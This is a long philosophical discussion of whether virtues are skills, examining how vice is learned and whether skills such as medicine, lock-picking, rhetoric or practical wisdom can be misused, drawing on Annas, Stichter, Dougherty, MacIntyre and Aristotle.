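In her fuller discussion, *Virtue, Skill and Vice* (2015), Annas asks how people come to have vices if they acquire virtues much as they acquire practical skills. Someone learning a skill or a virtue looks up to people who already have it and tries to improve, but vice does not seem to develop this way. People do not become cowards by admiring famous cowards, and a man who has run away does not ask himself whether he should have been more cowardly.

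Yet a vice can be as settled as a virtue. Some people cheat without any struggle. Annas rejects the idea that vice is giving in to temptation, because someone who gives in still thinks he is doing wrong. Vicious people are not always after quick pleasures, either. Inspector Javert, in Victor Hugo's *Les Misérables*, hunts one man for years and gets very little comfort out of it. Annas also denies that vice is simply a failure to learn virtue, since some vices require intelligence and imagination.

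Annas observes that a cruel person may understand other people's feelings as well as a tactful person does. Suppose two dinner guests guess that their host has lost his job. One steers the conversation away from work, and the other waits for a silence and asks how the office is. Both had to notice the same things about him, and they could do so without wishing him well.

Annas uses two examples to consider the idea that tact and cruelty are one skill with two ends. A fine painter produces kitsch because it sells, and a skilled batsman takes a betting syndicate's money to play badly at an agreed point in a cricket match. She accepts that both have a skill and put it to a mistaken end, but she thinks they are poor models for virtue and vice. If virtue worked this way, a person could first build up a virtuous disposition and only then decide whether to aspire to be virtuous. The examples also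 leave out the settled character of vice, because the painter might be perfectly happy with her kitsch or ashamed of it.

Annas then supposes instead that the painter only ever learned to paint pictures that would sell, and that the batsman learned cricket with match-fixing in mind. They have learned something, but they treat the standards of painting and cricket only as a means to money. The painter stops practising once her pictures sell, and the batsman practises losing as much as winning. Annas thinks they have limited their skill by misdirecting their learning. If they are entirely pleased with the result, they are also mistaken about what painting and cricket are.

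She gives a parallel account of vice. A man has run an honest business successfully for many years, and his son learns it from him, focusing at every stage on how much money it makes. The son learns the same marketing as an honest pupil would, but he also notices dishonest opportunities that never occurred to his father. Eventually he cheats his clients without a qualm. He never aimed to be dishonest. Both men wanted money, but the father's honesty limited how he pursued it.

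The son has cleverness, in Aristotle's sense, without practical wisdom. Annas adds that his indifference to honesty and his mistaken opinion of it will reinforce each other, because the less he cares about clients, the sillier honesty will seem to him. But she thinks vices seldom grow large without courage and self-control, so even an ambitious swindler has to value some of what virtuous people value.

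On this account, people learn a vice partly as they learn a skill. Vicious people learn many of the same lessons as virtuous people but do not aspire to become a certain kind of person. This helps answer the objection, which Dougherty lists separately, that skill has no counterpart to vice. The painter who is content to make kitsch does not want to change, unlike the violinist with the bad bow hold, and this makes her more like a miser.

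### The doctor who learned properly

The account fits the murdering doctor less well than the son. He went wrong while he was learning, but she may have wanted only to heal people for fifteen years before she thought of murder. By Annas's distinction, she acquired the skill properly and then put it to a mistaken end, as the fine painter did. Annas can say that the standards of medicine ought to have restrained her, but this does not show that her skill is deficient.

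People who learn a skill for the wrong end, such as money, may still become just as skilled if mediocre work doesn't pay. The painter could stop practising early because her customers were easy to please, but a forger of old masters, who also paints only for money, cannot. Stichter points out that a doctor who wants to get rich must first become an expert at healing, and has to concentrate on her patients' welfare, especially during an operation. Similarly, a batsman must be good enough to make the team before he is of use to a betting syndicate.

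Annas has a better case when she says that a painter who sees only prices when she looks at pictures misunderstands painting, because she is missing what other painters care about. But a forger who cares only about prices may still see at once which of two canvases is better painted, while a sincere amateur can't tell.

### Habits and two-way abilities

The philosopher Will Small objects to a different part of Annas's comparison. Annas wants to explain the intelligence of virtue by the intelligence of skill, so she has to distinguish skills from mere habits, which people also acquire by repetition and act on without stopping to work out what to do. She holds that skilled people, unlike people acting from habit, can explain what they are doing. Small argues that this is incompatible with her view that skilled people act immediately. He argues instead that skill is intelligent because it is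 a two-way ability, as Aristotle described. Since a virtue is not a two-way ability, he concludes that virtues and skills do not share an intellectual structure.

A commuter who always turns left out of the station may still turn left the day after he moves house, because his habit works in only one direction. By contrast, a taxi driver who knows the quickest way to the airport also knows how to take a stranger there by a very long one. If Small is right, the driver's ability to cheat a passenger comes with the understanding that makes his ability a skill and not a habit, so it doesn't reveal a gap in his skill.

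This counts against the claim that misuse shows a lack of skill, but it doesn't show that skills lack proper ends. The taxi driver's skill exists to get people where they want to go, even though he can use it to delay them. Nawar similarly suggests, on Plato's behalf, that a skill could be two-way and still aim at one of the two results. Aristotle's view that medicine concerns health first and disease only derivatively fits this suggestion.

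Small's contrast with virtue is less secure. The tactful dinner guest also understands both how to hurt his host and how to avoid it, since he must know which question would hurt in order not to ask it. If understanding how to bring about either of two opposite results makes a skill intelligent, his tact relies on the same sort of intelligence. Small could answer that this understanding is not itself tact, because tact also includes wanting to spare the host. But then tact differs from a skill because it includes a motive, which was Aristotle's point.

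### Plato on skills that seek someone's good

Annas's reply would be much stronger if every skill had a good end. Plato's Socrates defends something like this in the first book of the *Republic*. Thrasymachus, another visiting teacher, claims that justice is whatever benefits the stronger, and Socrates answers that the end of a skill is the good of whatever it deals with, as the end of medicine is the good of the body.

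Nawar doubts that Plato was firmly committed to this, because Socrates is arguing from what Thrasymachus himself believes. To defend his account of rulers, Thrasymachus has said that, strictly speaking, no expert makes mistakes. When a doctor errs, his knowledge has failed him, and at that moment he is not a doctor. *On the Art*, an ancient defence of medicine, also holds that genuine doctors do not err, and that a doctor succeeds by making the right diagnosis and giving proper orders, whether or not the patient recovers.

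On Thrasymachus's standard, people with a skill succeed when they attempt what the skill enables them to do, so a surgeon whose hand slips is not at that moment a surgeon. The standard does not make the poisoner any less of an expert, because she was not trying to heal anyone and so did not fail at it.

It is also unclear whose good a skill seeks. Medicine benefits the body it treats, but shoemaking does not benefit the leather. Nawar therefore considers the weaker claim that every skill produces some good. This fits the *Gorgias*, where Socrates denies that rhetoric and cookery are real skills because they aim only at pleasure. But in the *Sophist*, another of Plato's dialogues, the main speaker seems to treat hunting by force, which includes piracy and enslavement, as part of a skill, though he may not speak for Plato here. Even so, a general theory that skills have good ends must either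 explain how the pirate's end is good or deny that he has a skill.

### Medicine and lock-picking

Medicine is the best case for Annas. Its proper end is health, which is good for the person who has it, and doctors do not decide what health is, because a broken leg won't bear weight whatever they think. They have more say in what medicine is for. A surgeon who sterilises a man at his request stops a healthy bodily function, and a doctor who eases a dying woman's pain does not make her well. Many people think neither doctor is misdirecting medicine. If they are right, its end must be wider than health, perhaps the patient's good, and doctors, patients and lawmakers argue about what that includes.

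The poisoner betrays medicine on any of these views, but more training would not correct her. She has nothing more to learn about the dose, and her hospital would want to keep her away from patients partly because she knows so much. The Hippocratic oath suggests that ancient doctors recognized that medical skill could be used to kill. Those who took it swore not to give a deadly drug, which would have been unnecessary if learning medicine ruled it out.

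Someone who picks a lock aims to open it without the key. He succeeds if it opens, and an open lock is neither good nor bad in itself. A locksmith and a burglar may pick the same lock equally well. Letting people into their own homes is the purpose of the locksmith's trade, not of lock-picking. A hobbyist who opens padlocks at his kitchen table has no such purpose, and he is no worse at picking locks for lacking it.

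The burglar therefore wrongs the householder without acting against the end of lock-picking, which is to open locks. To act against that end, he would have to fail on purpose, like a locksmith who jams a lock he could have opened so that he can sell the customer a new one. We would call this locksmith dishonest, but we would not doubt that he understands locks.

### Rhetoric and torture

Gorgias thinks that the end of rhetoric is persuasion. Aristotle says more cautiously that its task is to find the available means of persuasion, and in the *Rhetoric* he compares it to medicine, since doctors can treat even incurable patients well. On either view, a demagogue who talks his city into a disastrous war may have spoken perfectly. Socrates would deny that the demagogue has a skill, but the demagogue has learned to win over many kinds of audiences in changing circumstances, and he can do this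 whether or not we call it a skill.

Courts and parliaments may want more from speakers than persuasion. A lawyer who wins by misleading a jury acts against the purpose of his skill if that purpose is to help juries reach just verdicts. If the purpose is to persuade them, he acts against it when he deliberately makes a weak speech because he thinks his client is guilty. We might blame him in both cases, but neither is evidence that he can't speak well.

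Torture is a skill with a bad end. Stichter thinks that the end of any skill is essentially fixed, as winning is in chess, and that an expert need not judge whether that end is worth pursuing. A torturer's employers may decide that they want confessions or a frightened population, and he can work hard to provide either. Annas compares virtue only with skills that involve a drive to improve, but a torturer can have that drive too.

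Suppose a torturer secretly spares his prisoners and teaches them to scream convincingly. He has betrayed the proper end of torture, but he is no less skilled, since the deception may take everything he knows about how people in pain behave. We would admire him. So to tell whether someone who misdirects a skill has done wrong, we also need to know whether the skill's proper end was good. Annas's complaint about the murdering doctor depends on the goodness of health as much as on the misdirection.

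Matthews (2025), in *Vice, Skill, and the Non-Ideal*, argues that some epistemic vices, which are vices concerning knowledge such as intellectual dishonesty, have skills of their own. Philosophers have tended to describe these vices as lacking the skills that go with the corresponding virtues. Zagzebski says that they leave people with "anti-skills", and Lani Watson links many intellectual virtues to asking good questions and many intellectual vices to asking bad ones. Matthews traces this tendency partly to what Charlie Crerar calls the inversion thesis, the assumption that vice must have the opposite of whatever virtue has, or else lack it.

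In Matthews's main example, a boss tells his intern, Samantha, to hide evidence of their company's malpractice. She refuses at first but gives in because he could easily replace her. With practice and her colleagues' praise, she becomes very good at it, and the company offers her a job. In another version, her boss, Samuel, develops the same skill without any pressure. Matthews allows that a clumsy intern could be just as dishonest, so the vice does not require the skill, but thinks people with the skill are worse because acquiring it took motivation and commitment.

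Samantha resembles the businessman's son, since she wants a job and gradually stops caring about the truth. Samuel may want to keep other people from knowing the truth, which would make him the kind of person Annas sets aside when she declines to discuss vice as a positive aspiration to evil. Matthews's cases are imaginary, but people plausibly do become expert at destroying records. Whether the end of this skill is bad depends on who is looking for the records. For example, a clerk who hides a list of names from the secret police may use the same methods as Samantha.

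### MacIntyre on goods internal to a practice

We identified the purposes of these skills by considering what patients, customers, juries and employers want. The philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre looks instead to the activity itself. In *After Virtue* (1981), he describes a "practice" as a complex, cooperative and socially established activity with its own standards of excellence, such as chess, physics or medicine. People who try to meet these standards can achieve what he calls internal goods, which are available only through that practice or others like it. Money and status are external goods, because there are always other ways to get them.

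MacIntyre imagines bribing a clever child with sweets to play chess, with extra sweets for winning. While the child plays only for sweets, he has every reason to cheat if he can get away with it. But he may come to value what chess itself offers, such as a particular kind of analytical skill and strategic imagination. If he cheats then, MacIntyre says, he defeats himself and not his opponent.

The child playing for sweets is much like the painter who learns only to sell kitsch. MacIntyre adds an account of what such learners miss. He thinks the people who have taken part in a practice set its standards, and that a newcomer has to accept their authority before he can sensibly criticise them. He also thinks a practice's goals change over time, as those of medicine seem to have done.

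MacIntyre's idea therefore supports Annas in the case of medicine. It does not extend to skills in general, because he says a practice is never just a set of technical skills. Architecture is a practice in his sense and bricklaying is not, and lock-picking is presumably more like bricklaying. He also allows that some practices may simply be evil, though he doubts that torture is a practice.

He also doesn't say that misuse makes anyone less able. He allows that a great violinist may be vicious and a great chess player mean-spirited. He thinks such people rely on the virtues of others to keep the practice going, and deny themselves internal goods that even mediocre players can enjoy. If he is right, a grandmaster who cheats for prize money loses something important but can still beat nearly everyone without cheating.

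### Counting skills by their ends

Annas could also defend her reply by counting poisoning as a separate skill that merely takes its pharmacology from medicine. The argument from bad ends would then lose its most familiar example.

But this only changes how we describe the poisoner, who has the same knowledge as before. We could protect any skill in the same way, for example by saying that dishonest persuasion is a different skill from honest persuasion. If we did this whenever someone misused a skill, it would be trivially true that nobody can misuse one, and virtues would be no more like skills than before.

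Redescription also fails for the doctor who revives a prisoner for his torturers, since anyone would agree that she is practising medicine. Annas has good reason to say that some skills have good ends, and this explains why we feel that a doctor who poisons her patient has betrayed medicine but don't feel that a burglar has betrayed lock-picking. But the doctor who poisons her patient is as skilled as she was before, which is all the argument from bad ends requires.

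## Being skilled at medicine and being a good doctor

A doctor who poisons a patient is as skilled as she was before, but we would no longer call her a good doctor. Some philosophers who compare virtues with skills try to use this difference to answer the misuse argument. They think we should compare a kind person with a good doctor, who is skilled at medicine and also committed to practising it properly, rather than with someone who is only skilled.

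### Good at tennis

In "Two Faces of Responsibility" (1996), Gary Watson distinguishes being "good at" playing tennis from being a good tennis player overall. He says that a half-hearted effort on the court would not show that a player lacked proficiency, but might count against him as a tennis player. A good tennis player also has "a commitment to the game, a responsibility to its distinctive demands". Watson adds that "good tennis player" is rather like "good human being" in this way.

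Stichter explains why we can learn so little about someone's proficiency from their lack of effort. Suppose an expert tennis player doesn't bother to try one afternoon and plays a mediocre match. A spectator who has never seen her before can't tell whether she is an expert who isn't trying or an average player who is, and he will probably assume she is average. Her opponent may know exactly how good she is and still think less of her as a tennis player, because she wasted his afternoon and didn't seem to care about the game.

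The distinction between being skilled and being good is more familiar in medicine than in tennis. Most people who call someone a good tennis player mean only that she plays well, but we readily say that a brilliant surgeon is a bad doctor if she neglects her patients. Perhaps this is because patients depend on a doctor's commitment far more than anyone depends on a tennis player's.

### Judging the performer

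Stichter applies Watson's distinction to three kinds of behaviour that count against a person's virtue but apparently not against her skill: making only a half-hearted effort, performing well for an ulterior reason, and going wrong on purpose. He replies that we usually judge only the performance when we think about skill, but also judge the person when we think about virtue. He argues that if we judge the person for both skill and virtue, the verdicts agree.

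His reply works best for cases of half-hearted effort. A surgeon who operates half-heartedly is a bad doctor, even if she operates expertly when she tries. So is a doctor on duty who leaves an emergency patient untreated because she doesn't feel like working. We criticise both for a lack of commitment, just as we criticise a man who makes a half-hearted attempt at kindness.

The surgeon who works only for money is a harder case for Stichter, because she tries as hard as anyone and her patients get well. He supposes that her interest in money makes her more likely to recommend expensive, unnecessary operations. We would then think her a bad doctor, however expertly she performed them. But she would be harming her patients, and we could object to that without knowing her motive. The nephew who visits his aunt for the sake of an inheritance does nothing objectionable during his visits, and we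 deny that he is kind purely because of his motive. A surgeon who really resembled him would recommend exactly the operations her patients needed, perhaps because she had calculated that an honest reputation pays better in the long run. Some people would say that she falls short of being an ideal doctor, but hardly anyone would say that she isn't a good doctor at all, as we say that the nephew isn't kind at all.

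Stichter accepts part of what Aristotle says about deliberate error. A chess master who throws a game is more skilled than a player who makes the same mistake while doing her best. But Stichter thinks the second player is better in another way, because she is committed to the game. If we rank the players by commitment, the deliberate mistake is worse than the accidental one, which is how Aristotle ranked mistakes in the case of virtue.

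Woodcock (2020), in *Thinking the Right Way (at the Right Time) about Virtues and Skills*, doubts that this ranking has anything to do with skill. He imagines a chess player who wins when he wants the prize money and secretly loses on purpose when losing pays better. Woodcock considers this player a genuine expert, and thinks that when we criticise him as a performer, we are really expressing a preference for people who have basic integrity as well as skill.

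If Woodcock is right, the reply has a further problem, because integrity is itself a virtue or something close to one. If a good chess player must be honest as well as skilled, we can hardly learn what honesty is by comparing honest people with good chess players.

Stichter's *The Role of Motivation and Wisdom in Virtues as Skills* points out that we can judge a virtuous action apart from the person who does it. A businessman who is fair only because fairness is good for business has still treated his customer fairly. So with both skills and virtues, we can judge the performance and the performer separately. But we use the word "skilled" differently from the word "just". We call a surgeon skilled because of what she can do, whatever her motives, but we don't call the businessman just merely because of what he did. The misuse argument is about skill and justice, and Stichter's reply makes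 the two cases alike by changing the subject from skilled people to good doctors and good chess players.

### The motivation to become an expert

Stichter has another argument, which does not depend on Watson's distinction but on the years of motivated practice that expertise takes.

According to the research Stichter cites, once people reach an acceptable level of performance, further experience may make performing easier without making it better. To improve, they have to choose a particular weakness to work on, look for feedback on their mistakes, and learn to monitor themselves for times when they have no coach. Someone can become rich through an inheritance or stay thin because of a fast metabolism, but Stichter thinks that even naturally talented people cannot become experts without this kind of practice.

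Dougherty's reply that what a person needs to acquire a skill need not be part of the skill also applies to this effort. Some people could not have learned to ski without rich parents, but having rich parents is not part of being able to ski. He also argues, against Annas, that a drive to improve belongs to people, not to skills. Perhaps we should expect all doctors to keep trying to improve at medicine, but we do not expect this of everyone who knows some medicine.

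Stichter himself allows that an expert can choose not to try, as long as she doesn't do so too often. This is enough for the misuse argument. The poisoner needed years of motivation to become a doctor, but she does not lose her skill when she decides to kill someone.

The research also leaves open what the motive has to be. Woodcock's example is the tennis champion Andre Agassi, who wrote in his memoir that he hated tennis and had deliberately lost at least one match because he was afraid his wig would fall off. Woodcock thinks Agassi was all the more skilled for having achieved so much with so little dedication to the sport for its own sake. Agassi presumably had other strong reasons to practise.

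The psychologist Darcia Narvaez, whom Stichter quotes, says that learning a skill changes what people want, so that an expert comes to desire excellence in her field. This may well be true of most experts, but a vain surgeon can desire excellence as much as a compassionate one and spend as many hours pursuing it. A man who practised comforting people for ten years because he wanted their admiration would become good at it, but he still would not be kind.

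### Being open to criticism

Dougherty also has several objections to judging the performer. People who think that skill is a mere capacity hold that someone can be skilled and never perform, so Stichter must account for such people. Dougherty supposes that Stichter would extend his claim to them, so that anyone who has a skill can be criticized for a lack of commitment to it.

But being open to criticism for a lack of commitment is not the same as being committed. If we accurately criticise a surgeon for her indifference to medicine, then she is indifferent, and we have not shown that her skill includes any motivation to use it well. The criticism makes sense only if a person can have the skill without the commitment. We can say that a surgeon is highly skilled but doesn't care about healing anyone, whereas we cannot say that a man is very kind but doesn't care about anyone's good.

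Dougherty also denies that everyone with a skill is open to this sort of criticism. A retired surgeon may still be better at replacing hips than most of her former colleagues, but nobody calls her a bad doctor for spending her mornings gardening, because she no longer has a doctor's duties. Stichter's examples are persuasive because they concern people who have those duties, such as a doctor working in an emergency room, who is open to criticism because of her job rather than her skill.

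### Making commitment part of the skill

One could answer Dougherty by saying, as Birondo does, that real expertise includes commitment. Birondo thinks Watson should have gone further in this direction. Aristotle held that being a good human being or a good flute player depends on performing the characteristic activity of that kind well. Birondo concludes that a good tennis player is someone who performs well as a tennis player, so if half-hearted play counts against her being good, it also counts against her expertise. He distinguishes this robust expertise from an "anemic" skill, which is only the ability to do something.

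Birondo's first example is a doctor who makes half-hearted attempts at routine, life-saving operations. When she says she could do them properly if she really wanted to, Birondo thinks she sounds like a man who insists he could be faithful to his wife if he really wanted to. His second example is the boxer Roberto Duran, who quit in the eighth round of his 1980 championship rematch against Sugar Ray Leonard. Birondo thinks quitting counted against Duran's expertise, although Duran presumably kept his skill in the anemic sense.

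Birondo also imagines a prosecutor whose procedural errors cause a mistrial, so that a war criminal goes free. He says that discovering she made the errors on purpose would not restore our confidence in her expertise as a prosecutor. But we may have lost confidence in both her knowledge of procedure and her trustworthiness. The discovery does restore our confidence that she knows the rules, perhaps better than her colleagues do, though it doesn't make us willing to give her another case.

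We could use the word "expertise" for both things together. A defender of the misuse argument could then restate it in terms of anemic skill, which Duran kept and the poisoner keeps, and conclude that no virtue is an anemic skill. Birondo would agree. On his account, expertise in the robust sense can also serve bad ends, since he accepts that drug cartel hitmen could have it.

### Filling a role well

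Dougherty leaves the account of skill unchanged and looks for commitment in roles that involve skills. He thinks philosophers on both sides have misunderstood the comparison between virtue and skill by comparing the virtuous person with people who merely have skills. He thinks they should compare her with people who are good in these roles, like good cobblers, doctors and tennis players.

A role, as Dougherty understands it, is a position, not necessarily a job, that gives someone a continuing task within some field of activity. A tennis player ought to play tennis and a doctor ought to see patients because of the positions they occupy, and someone who merely has the same abilities has no such obligation. Unlike MacIntyre, who excluded bricklaying from what he called practices, Dougherty counts it as a field with a role of its own.

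A person needs the skill to be good in such a role, because a doctor who knows no medicine will succeed only by accident. She must also do the task reliably, at the right times and in the right ways. In some roles, Dougherty argues, the best people are committed to the activity for its own sake. A good tennis player plays because she is a tennis player, whereas someone who is merely skilled at tennis may play for exercise or to please a friend.

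Dougherty defends this claim about commitment with an imaginary interview in which Serena Williams, who has just won Wimbledon, says that she doesn't care about tennis and played only for the prize money. He thinks this would lower her standing as a tennis player, although it would not make her a bad one. Someone who played just as well and as reliably, but who cared about tennis itself, would be a better player. Similarly, in his view, a husband who treats his wife well for an ulterior reason is a better husband than one who treats her badly, but not as good as one who is committed to her.

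Agassi is a useful test of this because he said something similar. Woodcock admits that Agassi may not be an example for others to follow, and Dougherty could take this as agreement that Agassi was less than ideal. But it would be strange to move Agassi down a list of the best tennis players in history after reading his memoir. The husband is a more convincing example, but Dougherty knows that some readers will attribute this to the moral side of marriage, so he also offers tennis and art.

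Dougherty then treats being human as a role whose characteristic activity is living. The skill that goes with it is knowing how to live, and the virtuous person has this skill and is also committed to living well for its own sake. When Aristotle asks what the good of a human being is, he makes a similar comparison with flute players and sculptors, who have a characteristic activity as well as an ability. Unlike Dougherty, Aristotle thinks craftsmen exercise their skills for the sake of what they produce.

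A lack of effort always counts against a person's virtue but only sometimes counts against her as a doctor, because a doctor can retire or go home at the end of a shift. Birondo observes that being human, unlike being a physician, is not optional, so a person is never excused from trying to be just.

### Missing on purpose

Dougherty uses the idea of a role to answer the objection about deliberate errors. In his example, an archer who misses on purpose keeps his skill, but a good archer in a competition is committed to hitting the target as well as able to hit it. A deliberate miss therefore counts against him as a good archer, just as a deliberate lie counts against someone's honesty.

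The restriction to competition is sensible, because a chess master who loses to a child on purpose is not a worse chess player in any sense, and may be showing a commitment to chess by encouraging a beginner. Even in competition, there can be a good excuse for failing on purpose. If an archer misses the target because kidnappers have threatened his daughter, we do not think he cares too little about archery. Virtue seems to be similar, since the woman who testified against her brother also had a reason that cleared her of unkindness. In both cases, the person has to explain why they acted as they did, because having acted deliberately is no defence.

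The comparison therefore works well for deliberate error, but Dougherty still accepts Foot's claim about skill. He argues that a deliberate mistake counts against being a good doctor, which resembles virtue more closely than skill does.

Dougherty's answer to the objection about bad ends is less satisfying. He notes that the objection fails if virtues can serve bad ends, as some philosophers think, but he also tries to answer it on the assumption that they can't. The virtuous person, he says, aims at life going well as a whole. A good doctor need not aim at this as a doctor, but she does aim at doing well by the standards of medicine, just as a good cobbler aims at doing well by the standards of cobblery. Each has an end that belongs to the role, and Dougherty thinks this is enough for the comparison.

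This shows that people who are good in a role do not use their skills against the end of that role. The poisoner, for instance, is not a good doctor. But the objection was about bad ends, whether or not they conflict with the role. A skilled and reliable general, devoted to military strategy for its own sake, might plan a brilliant invasion of a harmless neighbouring country without falling short of any standard of generalship. He would be a good general, and he would be using the qualities that make him one to do something terrible.

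Dougherty would say that it is unfair to expect goodness in every role to amount to moral virtue. He is right that the example of the general does not refute his comparison, which concerns a different role, that of a human being. But then virtue can't serve a bad end because the end of this particular role is a good life, and we could have given that reason without mentioning roles.

### Devoted thieves and torturers

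Dougherty explicitly allows roles that harm society, such as that of a thief. We should therefore ask whether a thief who has all the skill he needs and works reliably would be a better thief if he also loved stealing for its own sake.

According to Dougherty, commitment makes people better only in some roles. He connects this with the value of the activity. If creating art is worth doing for its own sake, then an artist who paints only for money is missing something, and a wholly devoted artist is better. He mentions Irving Stone's novel about Vincent van Gogh, in which the painter goes without food so that he can pay his models. Stealing is presumably not worth doing for its own sake, so a thief who steals only for money isn't missing anything.

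This keeps the devoted thief from being a counterexample, but it means that commitment improves a person only if he is committed to something worthwhile. For example, one of two equally skilled torturers might hate the work and do it for the wages, while the other takes pride in it and stays late to perfect his methods. The second seems to be a worse man because of his commitment.

Stichter agrees that commitment is not enough, since someone might try hard to be good at deceptive advertising, or to be "the best Nazi they can be". He accepts that torturers can be responsive to the demands of their practice, but thinks they lack practical wisdom.

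The devoted torturer is consistent with Stichter's answer to the objection about motivation. That answer requires only that we can judge skilled people by their commitment, and we can judge the torturer by his. But the example does show that skill and commitment together can serve a bad end. So even if skills included commitment, the argument from bad ends would still count against the claim that virtues are skills.

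### Skill plus commitment

Stichter presents his reply as a defence of the thesis that virtues are skills. He rejects both the view that skills are mere capacities and the view that virtues are merely motives, because he thinks a virtuous person must both know how to act well and want to. Few opponents of the thesis would deny that virtues are more than motives. Zagzebski, for example, requires a virtuous person to succeed reliably as well as to have the right motive.

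Being a good doctor requires medical skill and commitment, but nobody thinks that it is itself a skill, or that medical students learn it as a separate technique after surgery and anatomy. If a virtuous person is like a good doctor, then virtue is like something that includes a skill but is not one. Dougherty concludes that virtue is not a skill, and says that Stichter tacitly relies on a feature that skilled people have in addition to their skill. He accepts that virtue is like a skill, but thinks this comparison tells us less than the comparison with roles.

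Stichter could say that we call a skill a virtue only when the person who has it also has the right commitment. The thesis would then be partly a matter of how we use words. Suppose a kind man becomes bitter and stops caring about other people. He may still notice when his neighbours are unhappy and know what would cheer them up, just as the retired surgeon still knows how to replace a hip. If we call what he has kept a skill, then he has lost none of his skill, but he is no longer kind.

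Dougherty's comparison also applies more easily to a person's whole character than to a single virtue. A good doctor corresponds to a good human being, and it is not obvious what in medicine would match kindness or patience. Being a good friend might be a closer parallel to kindness, since it requires both knowing how to help someone and caring about her. But we already expect good friends to be kind, so we would again be explaining a virtue by comparing it with something that includes it.

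The reply works better against a different claim, that the commitment in virtue has no counterpart outside morality. A chess player who studies every night because she loves the game has a settled concern for chess as well as an ability. Losing the ability alone would not make her stop caring whether she threw a game; she would have to lose the concern too. Her concern is for chess and not for other people, so it doesn't make her kind. But a philosopher who wants to understand how people come to care about doing something well while learning to do it can study chess players as well as virtuous people.

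## Whether practical wisdom is a skill that cannot be misused

People misuse a skill for reasons outside the skill, such as greed or pity. But a person with practical wisdom is supposed to weigh every reason she has, as the tennis player did when she gave up her match to help at the accident. So if practical wisdom is a skill, it may be one that nobody can misuse. That would be a counterexample to the misuse argument, which assumes that every skill can be misused.

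### Cleverness

In the *Nicomachean Ethics* (VI.12, 1144a23–b1), Aristotle describes cleverness as the ability to find the means to any goal, and says that we praise it if the goal is noble and call it villainy if the goal is bad. Practical wisdom requires cleverness, since a person can have good intentions without knowing how to carry them out, but Aristotle denies that cleverness is enough.

Aristotle holds that we work out what to do by starting from some view of what is best. He thinks only a good person sees this correctly, because vice distorts our view of it, so he concludes that nobody can be practically wise without being good.

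Cleverness has no proper end, so nobody can turn it against one as a poisoner turns medicine against health. Birondo calls it a "sub-skill" for this reason. But cleverness can serve any goal a person adopts, including a swindler's, which makes it very easy to use for a bad end. An ability can therefore extend to every goal a person might have and still do a great deal of harm.

### Using knowledge as ignorance

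In the *Eudemian Ethics*, Aristotle asks whether anyone can misuse virtue (VIII.1, trans. H. Rackham, 1981). The manuscripts are corrupt here, and editors have had to guess at several sentences, so any account of the argument is partly a reconstruction.

Aristotle begins with the eye. A person can use an eye to see normally, or he can squint so that one object looks like two, and either way he is using it as an eye. If he could sell the eye or eat it, that use would be only incidental to its being an eye. A politician who advertises his honesty to win votes uses it in roughly this incidental way, and few people would deny that this is possible. Aristotle is asking whether anyone can misuse a virtue as a virtue, in the way the squinting man misuses his eye as an eye.

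People can misuse knowledge. Someone who misspells a word on purpose, like Foot's teacher, uses his knowledge "as ignorance". Aristotle compares him to dancing girls who use their feet as hands and their hands as feet. If the virtues were forms of knowledge, a person could likewise use justice as injustice, doing unjust acts out of justice. Aristotle thinks this is impossible, so he concludes that the virtues are not forms of knowledge. Socrates starts from much the same comparison in the *Hippias Minor* but provisionally accepts the odd conclusion, whereas Aristotle uses it to reject the premise.

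In Inwood and Woolf's translation of *Book VIII* (2012), a man who misspells a word does not become ignorant by doing so, but only makes the mistake an ignorant man would make. Aristotle thinks even this has no parallel in justice, because nobody does out of justice what an unjust person does out of injustice.

Practical wisdom is a harder case because it looks like a form of knowledge. If it is one, a person could use it to act foolishly. Aristotle argues that when someone misuses another kind of knowledge, a higher kind diverts it. A teacher, for instance, uses his knowledge of how to teach to decide when to misspell a word. But practical wisdom is the highest kind, so no higher knowledge could divert it. Virtue of character cannot divert it either, since practical wisdom directs virtue.

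The remaining possibility is that desire misuses practical wisdom. When a man lacks self-control, a strong appetite can reverse the conclusion he reasons to. If an appetite could do this to practical wisdom, people could use wisdom unwisely. Aristotle answers that good desires should then be able to turn folly into wisdom, so that some people would act wisely out of folly, which he finds absurd.

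Good desires sometimes lead people to act well despite bad reasoning. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes it is wrong to help Jim escape from slavery, and he helps him anyway. But we admire Huck's heart and not his judgement, so Aristotle could say that Huck has not acted wisely.

A more serious difficulty comes from Aristotle's own observation that self-indulgence can spoil a man's use of his medical knowledge but cannot do the same to his ignorance. He explains that an ability includes the corresponding inability, so a just man can do everything an unjust man can. If that is right, we should expect bad desires to be able to misdirect wisdom even though good desires cannot make a fool wise. Greed can lead a doctor to misuse her training, for example, but kindness does not enable an untrained man to cure anybody. So the absurd result does not follow, at least as the text stands.

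Aristotle concludes that people become wise and good together. He says Socrates was right that "nothing is mightier than wisdom" but wrong to identify wisdom with knowledge, since wisdom is "another kind of cognition". He therefore agrees that nobody can misuse practical wisdom, and for that reason distinguishes it from medicine and spelling.

### A skill with no outside goal

Someone who holds that practical wisdom is a skill can still make use of Aristotle's point that nothing stands above it. The reply might go as follows:

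1. A person misuses a skill only for the sake of some goal outside that skill.
2. The end of practical wisdom is living well as a whole.
3. Every goal worth having has a place in living well.
4. So there is no goal outside practical wisdom that is worth misusing it for.
5. So practical wisdom could be a skill even though nobody misuses it.

Premise 1 fits the usual examples. The chess master loses because he wants the child to enjoy the game, and the poisoner kills because she wants an inheritance. Neither goal is part of chess or medicine. But suppose a woman gives up a promising career to look after her father. She deliberately does badly at her career, and if she is right that her father matters more, she lives well by doing so. When we look for a good reason to live badly, we seem to find only reasons to think that the life in question is good.

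Premise 2 assumes that a single ability covers the whole of life. *Flirting with Skepticism about Practical Wisdom* questions the standard account of that ability, using honesty as a case study, and ends by treating the view that no such trait exists as a serious possibility. If an honest person's judgement and a kind person's judgement are separate abilities, some goals fall outside the scope of each. Someone could then misuse his judgement about what to tell people in order to spare their feelings.

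Even if there is a single skill of living well, it does not follow that the skill never serves a bad end. Suppose a woman asks a colleague whether she should accept a job abroad. He sees that she would be miserable there, but he wants her office, so he urges her to go. He uses his good understanding of how lives go well to make hers go badly. If living well includes being fair to other people, he is living badly and can be called unwise. If it does not, he may be exercising the skill without fault. To rule out such unjust uses, anyone who says practical wisdom cannot be misused needs something close to the Socratic claim that nobody lives well by wronging others.

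### Knowing better

The reply also concerns goals worth having, and people often act without one. A man who knows that he should stop drinking and go to bed may have another glass without ever thinking that it matters more than his health. He is probably failing to use his wisdom rather than misusing it, so the argument from unused ability applies to him as it does to the idle doctor. Most of us have met someone who does this on a larger scale, giving his friends very good advice while his own life is a mess.

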